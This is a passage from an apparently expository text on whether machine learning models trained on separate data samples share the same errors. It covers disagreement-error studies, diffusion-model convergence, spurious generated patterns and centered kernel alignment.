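Finally, they used hand-written filters to remove the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to answer from such statistics. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video. The gap therefore widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average. But training still improved the score without video by 11.7 points on the remaining questions, so the filters had missed many of the regularities that the model could learn.

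## Experiments that redraw the training set and compare predictions

Changing the sampler exposes its artifacts. To look for sample accidents, researchers instead keep the sampler, redraw the training set and check whether the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one. Most have done this by splitting an existing dataset into non-overlapping parts.

An early experiment used adversarial examples, inputs with a small change chosen to make a network misclassify them. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training digits in half. They trained two small fully connected networks of different sizes on the first half, and a third network with the same design as one of those two on the second half. They then made adversarial examples for each network and tested them on the other two.

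A network trained on the second half of the digits misclassified 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for a network of the same design trained on the first half, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same strength. Amplifying the adversarial changes by about 60% raised the second network's error rate to 43%, while equally strong noise caused only 2.7% errors. The two halves shared no digits, so an accident in one half can't explain this. Something common to both halves, or to both networks, must have made the networks vulnerable to the same changes.

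Examples also transferred more often between networks trained on the same half. With the amplified changes, examples made for one of the first-half networks fooled the other 96% or 98% of the time, although the two differed in size. Between halves, the rates ranged from 22% to 50%. Before amplification, the difference was clear in only one direction. The difference could arise because each network learned some accidents of its own half as well as patterns present in both, but three networks and one split are thin evidence. The halves may also have been less independent than they look, because digits by the same writers probably appeared in both.

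In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples mainly to their linearity, and argued that this also explains why the examples transfer between architectures and training sets. That would make the cause a shared inductive bias. But the data must also contribute, because two linear models are vulnerable to the same changes only if they have learned similar weights. Two large samples from the same sampler would produce similar weights whether the patterns the models learned belonged to the task or were sampling artifacts.

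### Disagreement and error

Adversarial changes are deliberately extreme, so they reveal little about ordinary mistakes. To study these, Nakkiran and Bansal, who relabelled the cats in CIFAR-10, trained pairs of classifiers on equal-sized random subsets that shared no examples. They used image networks and a kernel method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), another kernel method on pictures of clothing, and decision trees on 92 smaller tasks.

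If each classifier has an error rate of ε, the two could disagree on none of the test inputs, if they make identical mistakes, or on up to 2ε of them, if they never err on the same input. Nakkiran and Bansal found that they disagreed on about ε. Two classifiers that are each right half the time on a ten-class problem would agree on about 28% of inputs if their mistakes were independent and evenly spread over the wrong classes. Under the pattern in Nakkiran and Bansal's results, they would agree on about 50%.

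This would happen if every input were either easy, so that all classifiers got it right, or so hard that they all guessed at random. On a hard input, a guess matches another guess exactly as often as it matches the correct label. Nakkiran and Bansal rejected this explanation because the error rates on individual images did not fall into two such groups. The equality also did not hold image by image. On some images the classifiers disagreed more often than they erred, on others the reverse was true, and the two kinds happened to balance. The images where errors outnumber disagreements matter here because models trained on separate samples tend to repeat the same wrong answer on them.

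Nakkiran and Bansal also offer preliminary evidence on whether planted label noise causes separate networks to make the same mistakes. If 20% of the training dogs are labelled "cat", a network trained on a fresh sample with fresh noise seems to call any given test dog a cat about 20% of the time. Like nearest-neighbour classifiers built from separate samples, two such networks would rarely both get the same dog wrong, here only 4% of the time.

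### Changing the data, the order or the starting weights

One would expect two networks to agree much more often if they had trained on the same data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, tested this. For networks h and h′, a random test input X and its label Y, they defined

Err(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y) and Dis(h, h′) = P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)).

The researchers were interested in disagreement as a way to estimate error because measuring it doesn't require labels. They compared pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of their training examples, only in their training data, or in both data and starting weights. The table shows average results for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 images each.

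| What differs within a pair | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Networks trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images disagreed almost as often as networks trained on different ones. The difference was between 4 and 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 10 on CIFAR-100.

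The size of the training set matters for this comparison because networks trained on more data make fewer errors and so disagree less. Every condition in the table used the same training set size, and the error rates are nearly equal. Jiang and colleagues also trained networks with many combinations of width, learning rate and other settings. In those experiments, the networks with different data each got half of the training set, but they don't specify how much data the same-sample pairs had, so the table is safer evidence. However, CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the table's 100 sets of 10,000 can't all be disjoint, and some of the "different" datasets may have overlapped. Any overlap would make the effect of the sample look slightly smaller than it is.

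These figures can also be used to estimate the variance components roughly, using the theory of paired comparisons. For class labels, the disagreement rate of a pair that shares neither sample nor seed equals the total variance of the predictions, summed over the classes, which is 34.8 points on CIFAR-10. Pairs that share the sample disagree on 30.7%, so the sample by itself contributes 4.1 points, or about an eighth of the total. The interaction between sample and starting weights contributes 35.4 + 30.7 − 34.8 = 31.3 points, or about nine tenths. The starting weights by themselves contribute nothing measurable. The proportions are similar on CIFAR-100.

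An interaction this large means that changing either the data or the starting weights alters nearly as many answers as changing both. If a ResNet-18 learns a chance pattern in its sample, a second run on the same sample may well not learn it. This undermines the hope, based on Neal and colleagues' results for wide single-layer networks, that models trained on one sample would agree closely enough to make the chance patterns they share easy to detect.

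Jiang and colleagues were surprised that the source of randomness made so little difference. They suggest that different starting weights may lead networks to rely on different predictive features of the same data. They did not test this, but they think it more promising than the idea that the first few training steps settle the outcome. If early steps did settle it, reordering a dataset would have a similar effect to replacing it, because either change makes the networks start on different examples. But that can't explain why networks that received the same examples in the same order from different starting weights disagreed just as much.

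### How much error two models share

A disagreement rate can be converted into a rate of shared error if there are only two possible answers. Suppose that each of two models errs on 10% of inputs, and that both err on a fraction s. Each is then wrong alone on 10% − s, and they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong alone. The disagreement rate is therefore 2(10% − s), which gives

s = 10% − (disagreement rate) / 2.

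If two binary classifiers each have a 10% error rate, independent errors would coincide on 1% of inputs, and the models would disagree on 18%. If a fresh-sample pair disagrees on 10%, as Nakkiran and Bansal's finding suggests, both models are wrong on 5%. For same-sample pairs, Jiang and colleagues found error rates of up to about 1.3 times the disagreement rate. At that upper limit, models with a 10% error rate disagree on 7.7% of inputs and are both wrong on about 6.2%.

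In this illustration, redrawing the sample removes only 1.2 of the 6.2 points of shared error. About four fifths survives, so most of the shared error can't be due to accidents in a common training set. Models trained on separate draws can still agree on a wrong answer, and without the answer key, the 5% of inputs where they do would look just like the inputs both get right. The surviving error could come from a sampler artifact, the learners' shared bias, test inputs with faulty labels, or inputs so ambiguous that any learner would often get them wrong.

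The conversion is less informative for more than two classes, because two models can both be wrong but give different answers. The table's CIFAR-10 figures imply that pairs of models trained on fresh samples gave the same wrong answer on at most about 16% of images, and pairs that differed only in starting weights did so on at most about 18%. The figures don't give a useful lower limit.

Even with two classes, very different situations can produce the same rates. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, point out that models trained on independent samples err independently at any fixed input. Shared error beyond the 1% arises because some inputs are more error-prone than others. If q is the probability that a model trained on a fresh sample errs on a given input, the error rate is the average of q over all inputs, and the rate at which two such models both err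 is the average of q².

Comparing only two models may not reveal whether they inherited an artifact. Suppose the models guess at random on 20% of inputs and answer the rest correctly. Alternatively, suppose they all give the same wrong answer on 4.7% of inputs and each errs independently on 5.6% of the others. In both cases, each model is wrong on about 10% of inputs, and any two models disagree on about 10% and are both wrong on about 5%. Random guesses would not be evidence of inheritance, but a sampler artifact would produce unanimous errors. Comparing more models would distinguish the two cases. If ten models were trained on separate samples, all ten would be wrong on about 0.02% of inputs in the first case and 4.7% in the second.

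### Calibration and where it fails

Jiang and colleagues attribute the equality of disagreement and error to calibration. A large ensemble of trained models is calibrated if, across inputs, an answer given by a share q of the models is correct a share q of the time.

Suppose 90% of the models answer 1 on each of 1,000 inputs. Calibration implies that the correct label is 1 for 900 of these inputs and 0 for the other 100. A typical model errs on 10% of the 900 and 90% of the 100, for a total of 180 errors. The probability that one of two models answers 1 and the other answers 0 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so they also disagree on 180 inputs. If a fraction q of the models answer 1, the error and disagreement rates are both 2q(1 − q), so the two rates are equal on average over all the inputs. Jiang and colleagues prove this for any number of classes and any source of randomness in training, whether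 seeds or samples. They also show that a weaker form of calibration, averaged over the classes, is enough.

Under calibration, an answer that all the models give is always correct, so the models can't all err on the same 4.7% of inputs. Some of them can still err on the same inputs. In the example, two models are both wrong on 90 of the 1,000 inputs on average, and 81 of these are among the 100 inputs where the majority is wrong.

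When calibration is imperfect, Jiang and colleagues' measure of calibration error sets an upper limit on the gap between disagreement and test error. On CIFAR-10, the measure was 0.044 for ensembles whose members differed in both training data and starting weights, and 0.098 for ensembles whose members differed only in starting weights. The actual gaps were 0.012 and 0.030, so they were within the limit, as the theory requires, but the limit was loose. The theorem also doesn't explain why neural networks trained in the usual way should be calibrated, and disagreement can equal test error without calibration if calibration errors cancel out.

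Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and doubted that the theory is practical. They found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when someone would want to know how disagreement relates to test error. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, though they expect calibration to be a safe assumption when the test and training data come from the same distribution.

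Their own experiments show that disagreement can otherwise be far lower than error. They used PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches with the same seven classes in each style. Both networks in each pair started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, then trained on the same images in one style with different seeds. Networks trained on photographs misclassified 2.5% of new photographs and disagreed on 3.2%. The same networks misclassified 71.8% of sketches but disagreed on only 25.0%. Since they agreed on 75.0% of sketches and each was right on only 28.2%, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 46.8%.

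These networks shared their ImageNet weights as well as their training photographs, so the experiment doesn't show where the shared errors came from. A change of style also didn't always create a gap between disagreement and error. Networks trained on cartoons erred on 25.6% of the art and disagreed on 25.3%. But someone who had found that disagreement matched error on photographs, and assumed the same for sketches, would have estimated the error on sketches at 25% instead of 72%.

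A similar result is possible without any change of style. *Task Discovery* (2022) pairs a familiar labelling of a set of images, such as a facial attribute in CelebA (a collection of celebrity portraits), with an artificial labelling that networks can also learn. The training set contains only images on which the two labellings agree, and the test set contains only conflict probes, images on which they disagree. Every training label is correct, and only the selection of images is misleading, as with a planted sampler artifact. Such splits can make networks fail on the intended labels, but in most cases the networks still largely agreed with one another, so they had apparently generalised consistently to an unintended labelling.

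Calibration on data from the original sampler would therefore not protect against a strong artifact. In the toy world with only matching rows, models that copy *c* are perfectly calibrated on new data from the same sampler. On the conflict probes, they still all give the same answer, which is wrong every time.

### Shared failures in decisions about people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, also compared models from shared and separate samples, but for a practical reason. If employers or lenders build their systems from the same data, the same person might be rejected everywhere. To measure this, they divided the rate at which all the models fail on the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent:

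H = P(all models fail) / (product of the models' failure rates).

A ratio of 1 means failures coincide no more often than expected by chance. In the illustration with two models and 10% error, the ratio is 5 for fresh-sample pairs and about 6.2 for same-sample pairs.

The experiment used two protocols for drawing the training data. In the fixed protocol, all k models trained on the same n people. In the disjoint protocol, each model trained on a separate sample of n people, for kn people in total. Each model had the same amount of data under both protocols, so sample size can't explain a difference between them. The experiment ran 25 trials for each value of n, with five samples and five training runs per sample.

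One of the two main datasets covered 1,000 German credit contracts. One model predicted whether the credit risk was good or bad, and another predicted whether the credit amount exceeded 2,000. The other dataset was a large American census survey, on which three separate models predicted employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. The experiments on both datasets used logistic regression, support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks.

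The fixed protocol generally produced a higher ratio than the disjoint one, while the expected rate of joint failure was nearly identical in the two, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. But for logistic regression on the census data, the ratio was similar under both protocols at some sample sizes and higher under the disjoint protocol at others. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this reflects the instability of the measure, which counts a person only if every model fails. The small number of samples may also have contributed. There were only five, and repeating logistic regression on the same sample adds little because different runs should reach nearly the same solution.

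The protocols converged as n increased. This is expected if accidents cause the difference, since they weaken as samples grow.

The models within each trial shared people but not labels, because they performed different tasks. This makes the experiment an imperfect test of whether models inherit sampling accidents. A feature that happens to predict employment in one sample need not predict health insurance in the same sample, so two models for the same task might have shared more mistakes. Some accidents could still affect both predictions, since people without jobs are more likely to lack insurance. Having every model perform the same task would remove this complication.

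Bommasani and colleagues also compared failures for individuals with failures for racial groups. On the census data, the ratio for groups was close to 1 at every sample size, while the ratio for individuals was consistently higher. The shared mistakes fell on particular people but were not concentrated in particular racial groups, so an audit that compared only the groups' average error rates would have missed them.

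In another experiment, they trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in CelebA portraits. They expected more shared failures from models that all started from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on a large collection of captioned web images. Instead, models trained from scratch on CelebA shared more. They conjecture that these models learned idiosyncrasies of CelebA, and that CLIP's broader training discouraged this. The idiosyncrasies might be accidents of CelebA's particular portraits or artifacts of how its creators chose them. Training models from scratch on separate halves of CelebA could help distinguish the two.

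### When the sample leaves something out

Building on this work, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ask whether several models trained on one sample can be made to fail as independently as models trained on separate samples. They distinguish failures due to the sample from failures due to the seed. If a sample is unrepresentative around some input, most seeds will fail there, and retraining on the same sample won't help much. If most seeds succeed on a typical sample, a few repeated runs are unlikely to all fail.

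They prove that sample-driven failures sometimes can't be avoided without more data. Suppose qualified applicants from a small group make up a fraction p of the population. A sample of N people contains none of them with probability (1 − p)^N. If N = 1/p, this is about 37%, and every model trained on that sample may reject the whole group because nothing in the data distinguishes it from unqualified applicants. Three times as much data reduces the probability to about 5%, and five times as much to about 0.7%. In general, reducing the probability of a joint failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows with the logarithm of 1/γ.

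This is a chance omission from the sample, whereas the other experiments concern chance correlations between features and labels. An experimenter could plant such an omission by deleting every example of a rare combination of features from one sample and leaving it in the others. The deleted combination would then serve as the conflict probe.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for replicable learners, which usually produce exactly the same model from different samples if the seed is fixed. These learners' mistakes depend mainly on the seed, so repeated runs on one sample reduce the chance of a joint failure exponentially. The result doesn't apply directly to Jiang and colleagues' networks, which were far from replicable, because changing the data while keeping the starting weights altered about as many answers as changing both. Even so, the networks made quite different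 mistakes across repeated runs on one sample.

### Reused and fresh images

Generated data lets an experimenter supply new examples at every step of training, which goes further than dividing a dataset. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2021) did this in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, using several million synthetic pictures resembling CIFAR-10 that they produced with an image generator and labelled with a separate classifier. Some networks trained on the same 50,000 pictures about 100 times. Others trained for the same number of steps on about 5 million pictures, with no repeats.

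The two groups had similar test errors until the networks that reused pictures had almost completely fitted their training set. A network with an endless supply of new pictures can't learn the chance correlations of a fixed sample, because those in one batch disappear in later ones. If chance correlations in the 50,000 pictures had seriously raised the other networks' test errors, the gap should have been noticeable from early on. The experiment therefore suggests that such correlations do little damage during most of training.

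That may be because the networks had only weak chance correlations to inherit. Among 10,000 irrelevant features in a sample of 50,000, the strongest chance correlation is only about 0.02. A stronger spurious correlation, planted in the reused pictures and absent from the fresh ones, could have a much larger effect. The networks also may not have made the same mistakes, even though their error rates were equal. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, models trained on shared and separate samples had nearly the same accuracy but usually differed in how often they failed together.

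The synthetic pictures come close to having a known labelling rule, because the classifier that labelled them can also label any new picture. But the generator was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. If it learned a chance pattern from those photographs, that pattern became a sampler artifact in everything it generated, and both groups of networks were exposed to it.

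## Generative models trained on separate samples

An image generator that learns a chance pattern from its training images can repeat it in its output. To test whether this happens, researchers have trained pairs of generators on separate sets of images and compared the images they produce. Most of this work uses diffusion models, which many current image generators are based on, because they make the comparison unusually direct.

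### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise. During training, a program adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a clean image, and the network learns to predict the clean image by minimizing the average squared error. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction is an average of them, weighted by their probability given the noisy image. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

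If the denoising steps involve no further randomness, the network and the starting noise determine the picture. Two models that have learned the same denoising function will turn the same noise into the same picture, so any difference between their pictures comes from a difference between the models. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the pictures that seven diffusion models produced from the same starting noise. Even for the least similar pair of models, about 70% of the pictures matched closely, according to a network built to detect copied images. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders did not show this consistency.

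All seven models learned from the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so they might have agreed because they picked up the same chance patterns in that sample. Testing this requires models trained on different photographs.

### From copying to convergence

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA portraits, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. The subsets ranged from one image to 100,000. Before training, they removed near-duplicates, since copies of one portrait could otherwise have ended up in both subsets. They defined near-duplicates as images with a cosine similarity above 0.95. This measure compares two images pixel by pixel and equals 1 when they are identical apart from a uniform scaling of their pixel values.

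With 100 training images or fewer, each network reproduced portraits from its own subset, so the same noise led to two different faces. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled training portraits but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the portraits in either subset. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found the same change with pictures of bedrooms, and with a second network design that had about a tenth as many weights. The convergence was not perfect, however, and in one example the two networks began with the same noise but moved towards different faces from about halfway through the generation process.

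Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on the same small set of images also matched each other, because they all copied that set. If whole images are treated as the sample accident, the two studies together fit the expected pattern. Models trained on small samples agree if they share the sample and disagree if they don't. At large sample sizes, models agree in both cases. The comparison is loose because the studies used different images and networks.

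Kadkhodaie and colleagues gave both models the same starting noise and the same sequence of new noise added at every step, though accounts of this research often mention only the starting noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the published networks to separate the effects of the two. The average cosine similarity between the generated faces was 0.91 when the models shared the added noise and 0.02 when they didn't. When they shared the added noise, using different starting noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89. The added noise therefore largely determines which face is generated in this procedure. But networks trained on few portraits turned shared noise into different faces, so sharing noise isn't enough to make models agree.

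Emmerling and colleagues also trained two models on separate sets of only 500 butterfly pictures and again obtained highly similar images. The sample size at which models converge therefore varies. Training length may matter too, because the butterfly models had less opportunity to memorise their pictures, with 50 passes through them compared with 1,000 for the face networks.

### What the two samples have in common

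Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, traced much of the agreement to simple statistics. They trained networks on two separate sets of 30,000 faces and compared them with the best linear denoiser, which uses only the average face and the covariances between pixels. Those covariances define a set of principal components, which are patterns in which pixels vary together. If a component has variance λ, the linear denoiser keeps a fraction

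λ / (λ + σ²)

of the noisy image's deviation from the average face along that component. A component with 100 times the variance of the noise keeps 99% of its deviation, while one with a hundredth of the noise variance keeps only 1%.

Linear denoisers fitted to the two sets generated almost identical faces, which also looked similar to those from the networks. This is unsurprising because chance has little effect on correlations between pixel values in large samples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used here, has 3,072 values and about 4.7 million pairs of values. If all the values were unrelated, the strongest chance correlation in 30,000 images would be only about 0.03. The networks agreed better on faces closer to the linear prediction, but the correlation was just 0.24, which leaves most of the variation in agreement unexplained.

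Wang and colleagues then deliberately divided the faces into two sets that differed in mean or variance along one principal component. Networks trained on these sets produced faces that were much less alike. The experiment in effect changed the sampler while drawing from the same pool of images, and it shows that the earlier convergence depended on the two sets having the same statistics.

Convergence on 100,000 images is strong evidence that accidents of the sample have little effect on the overall picture, but it does not rule out sampler artifacts or a shared inductive bias. If CelebA's compilers happened to choose more smiling portraits of women than of men, both halves would contain that skew, and both networks would presumably reproduce it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance between models trained on different samples, and they describe this definition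 as "agnostic to model bias", meaning the error that all the models share.

An artifact can probably also pass from one generator to the next. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion model entirely on pictures generated by another diffusion model. Given the same noise, the two models produced closely matching pictures 80% of the time. The second model had evidently learned the first one's distribution quite well, so it would also have learned any strong artifact in that distribution.

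### Images with a known best answer

The true distribution of face photographs is unknown, so we can't measure how far a face generator is from it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore also trained networks on synthetic images for which the best possible result can be derived mathematically, at least approximately.

The first kind of image had smooth regions separated by smooth contours, with a number α controlling the smoothness. As the noise level σ decreases, the best achievable squared error falls in proportion to σ^(2α/(α + 1)). With α = 4, for example, halving the noise cuts the error to about a third. Networks trained on 100,000 such images came close to this rate at each smoothness tested. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the networks preserved waves that followed the contours and filled the smooth regions. Earlier work had shown that such patterns are nearly ideal for these images.

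The same preference caused errors on other images. Each image in a second set showed a disk that varied only in horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. When there is little noise, an ideal denoiser keeps only these five directions of variation and removes the noise in all the others, which leaves a squared error of 5σ². The network kept the five directions but also kept waves along the disk's edge and across the background. Its performance fell further below the ideal as the noise decreased.

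A third test used faces whose pixels were shuffled, in the same random order for every face. The shuffle loses no information, so an ideal denoiser could restore the original order, remove the noise and shuffle the pixels again. The network still performed much worse than on ordinary faces. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels, and in these images neighbouring pixels came from unrelated parts of the face.

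The network was trained on 100,000 examples of something as simple as a disk, so its errors probably come from its inductive bias rather than from chance patterns in the data. Two networks trained on separate sets of disks would presumably both preserve the unnecessary waves.

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, found the same error in models trained with three different objectives. They generated 100,000 two-dimensional points from twelve elongated clusters arranged in a spiral, a distribution for which the correct denoising direction is known at every point. All three models moved points too directly towards the centre instead of following the curve. With a simpler arrangement of round, well-separated clusters, all three learned the directions well.

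### Disagreement at low noise

Starting from pure noise mainly tests whether two models agree on the broad structure of an image. To test whether they also agree on fine detail, Pavlova and Wei trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 100,000 CelebA portraits, then started from a clean portrait with a small amount of noise added.

With heavy noise, the two networks changed the image in nearly the same direction, and their outputs moved closer together as denoising continued, but with slight noise the outputs moved apart. At the lowest noise level tested (σ = 0.001, where black is 0 and white is 1), the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.55. Two random directions in a 6,400-pixel image would almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero, so the networks still agreed far more than they would by chance, but they had clearly not learned the same function at this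 level.

The theory that Wang and colleagues developed for linear denoisers predicts where separate samples should cause disagreement. Along a component with variance λ, the variance between denoisers trained on different samples is proportional to

λ / (λ + κ)²,

where κ is the noise variance after an upward adjustment for the limited amount of data. This expression is largest when λ equals κ, and about 25 times smaller when λ is 100 times κ. With heavy noise, the disagreement therefore falls mostly on broad features such as the outline of the face. With slight noise, it shifts to fine details, whose small variances take more images to learn.

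This disagreement may be too small to matter in practice. Noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file with 256 levels, and Pavlova and Wei note that the outputs looked similar at every noise level. Below a noise level of about 0.05, the networks also denoised poorly, producing outputs further from the clean portrait than the noisy input was.

It is also uncertain how much of the disagreement comes from the training portraits. The two networks in each pair learned from different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Pavlova and Wei report that similarity at low noise fell towards zero with 1,000 training images or fewer, but levelled off at 0.55 to 0.60 with 10,000 or more. If chance differences between the samples were the main cause, ten times as much data should have reduced the disagreement further. Training two networks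 on the same 100,000 portraits with different seeds would help settle this.

### Patterns between copying and generalising

A diffusion model trained on an intermediate number of samples can repeatedly produce a picture that is not in its training set. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) call these pictures spurious patterns. The term comes from work on associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and recall them from partial or noisy versions. It does not refer to a spurious correlation with a label.

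Researchers classified generated pictures by searching for near-copies. They called a picture memorised if it had a near-copy in the training set, spurious if it had one only among the model's other outputs, and generalised if it had none in either place. One model trained on pictures of clothes repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none.

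Adding noise to training examples can create a peak where there is no example. Suppose the training set contains two points on a line, at −1 and +1. The noise spreads each point into a bell curve. The combined distribution has two peaks if the noise has a standard deviation below 1, and a single peak at 0 otherwise. Pham and colleagues use a similar argument to explain how a new pattern can arise, though they don't claim that every spurious pattern is a blend of training examples.

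They also trained models on points drawn from a circle. With two training points, the model reproduced both. With nine, some of its outputs clustered at places on or near the circle where there was no training point. With 1,000, the outputs spread around the whole circle. The true distribution is uniform around the circle, so those clusters were errors that a larger sample removed.

Pham and colleagues trained models on 38 sample sizes from each of four image datasets and generated four times as many pictures as each training set contained. In all four datasets, as the sample grew, the share of memorised pictures fell, the share of spurious ones rose and then fell, and generalised pictures came to dominate. Pham's doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), reports that wider networks made this transition at larger sample sizes, as expected if they can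 memorise more images. Generating eight times as many pictures as training images, instead of four, uncovered more spurious patterns near the peak, so the measured spurious share depends partly on how many pictures are generated.

Spurious patterns complicate the usual check for memorisation, because a generated picture that isn't in the training set can still result from an accident of which images were sampled. An easy test for this would be to train a second model on separate images and check whether it generates the same oddity, such as a shirt with one sleeve.

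### The sun and its shadow

A generator may also fail to satisfy a rule that every one of its training images obeys. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, drew simple pictures of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The sun and the shadow were always on opposite sides of the pole, and the sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow always lay on a straight line. If the sun is a horizontal distance l₁ from the pole and a height h₁ above its top, and the pole has height h₂ and a shadow of length l₂, this means that

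l₁h₂ = l₂h₁.

Three other tasks followed the same plan, each with one loose rule and one exact rule. In one, the loose rule was that two touching circles had different radii, and the exact rule was that the larger radius was √2 times the smaller.

Han and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 4,000 pictures for the sun task and 2,000 for each of the others, then measured the shapes in 2,000 generated pictures per task. Between 25% and 42% of these were invalid because some part was missing. Across all four tasks, only one picture broke a loose rule, but the pictures followed the exact rules only approximately. A straight-line fit to the relevant measurements had an R² between 0.57, for the circles, and 0.85, for the sun and shadow, where 1 is a perfect fit. The training pictures, measured the same way, gave values close to 1, so measurement error can't explain the lower values.

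Only 10 of the generated sun pictures satisfied the exact rule to within 1%, but this is a strict standard for images of 32 by 32 pixels, where a single pixel changes the length of a ten-pixel shadow by 10%. R² is a fairer measure, and 0.85 suggests that the model had learned a good deal about the relation between sun and shadow. Other model designs, larger training sets of up to 40,000 pictures, and images of 64 by 64 pixels led to the same overall conclusion. Adding a classifier to steer generation towards the exact rule raised R² only from 0.85 to 0.90 for the sun task and from 0.57 to 0.67 for the circles.

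Han and colleagues also prove that a simplified diffusion model retains a constant error on a rule of this type, however long it trains. But the network in the proof processes each part of the image separately, so the part that draws the shadow would have no information about the sun and could hardly be expected to get the shadow's length exactly right. Practical networks combine information across an image, so the experiments are better evidence about them.

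Every training picture obeyed the exact rule, so the models did not learn the error from incorrect examples. The error persisted with more data, which suggests an inductive bias, but comparing the shadows drawn by models trained on separate samples would give clearer evidence.

The success with the loose rules needs the same caution. Han and colleagues explain it by noting that the training data contained no picture with the sun and the shadow on the same side, and that diffusion models seldom generate arrangements so unlike their training data. But this explanation would also apply to an artifact. If the sampler had always placed the sun to the left of the pole, a model would probably have generated almost no suns on the right, even though the shadow rule allows them.

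## Comparisons of internal representations

Conflict probes test a model's outputs. Researchers also compare models' internal representations by giving two networks the same inputs and measuring how similarly the networks arrange them. The claim that large models are converging on the same representation of reality rests largely on such measurements, so it matters whether a shared artifact could also produce a high similarity score.

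### Centered kernel alignment

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of the network's layers produces for that input. Two networks' lists can't be compared number by number, because the seventh unit in one need not correspond to the seventh unit in the other, and the layers may differ in size. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this problem by measuring how similar the inputs' representations are to one another within each network, then comparing those similarities between networks.

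Suppose an experimenter runs n inputs through both networks and stores the lists as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables with n rows and n columns. Each entry of K measures how alike the first network makes two of the inputs, and L does the same for the second network. The experimenter centres both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, and computes

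CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the score.

If each network has a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. If the networks have several units, each holding one feature, and the features are uncorrelated with one another, the formula becomes

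CKA = Σ vᵢwᵢ / √(Σ vᵢ² · Σ wᵢ²),

where vᵢ and wᵢ are the variances of feature i in the two networks. Features with large variance dominate the score, whether or not the network uses them to answer.

In the toy world, *a*, *b*, *c* and the correct label are uncorrelated across the eight inputs. Suppose one network represents the label with variance 1 and *a* with variance 3, while another represents the label with variance 1 and *b* with variance 3. If both read their answer from the label unit, they always agree, but their CKA is only 1/10. Suppose instead that two networks both represent *a* and *b* with variance 3. The first also represents the label with variance 1 and answers correctly, while the second also represents *c* with variance 1 and outputs *c* as its answer. Their CKA is 18/19, or about 0.95, although they disagree on half the inputs.

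The score also depends on the test inputs. If one network represents only the label and another only *c*, their CKA is 0 across the eight inputs. It is 0.25 on data from the sampler that makes *c* match the label three times out of four, and 1 on data with only matching rows. So CKA can't separate the rule from the artifact on ordinary test data from a heavily skewed sampler.

### Same behaviour, different internals

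In theory, too, systems can behave alike without having similar internals. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies transducers, which take an input at each step, update a hidden state and produce an output. A transducer needs only two states to alternate between 0 and 1, but one with four states can do the same, and a mapping that merges states turns it into the two-state machine. But Cifuentes proves that some simple behaviours have implementations that no such mapping connects, even approximately.

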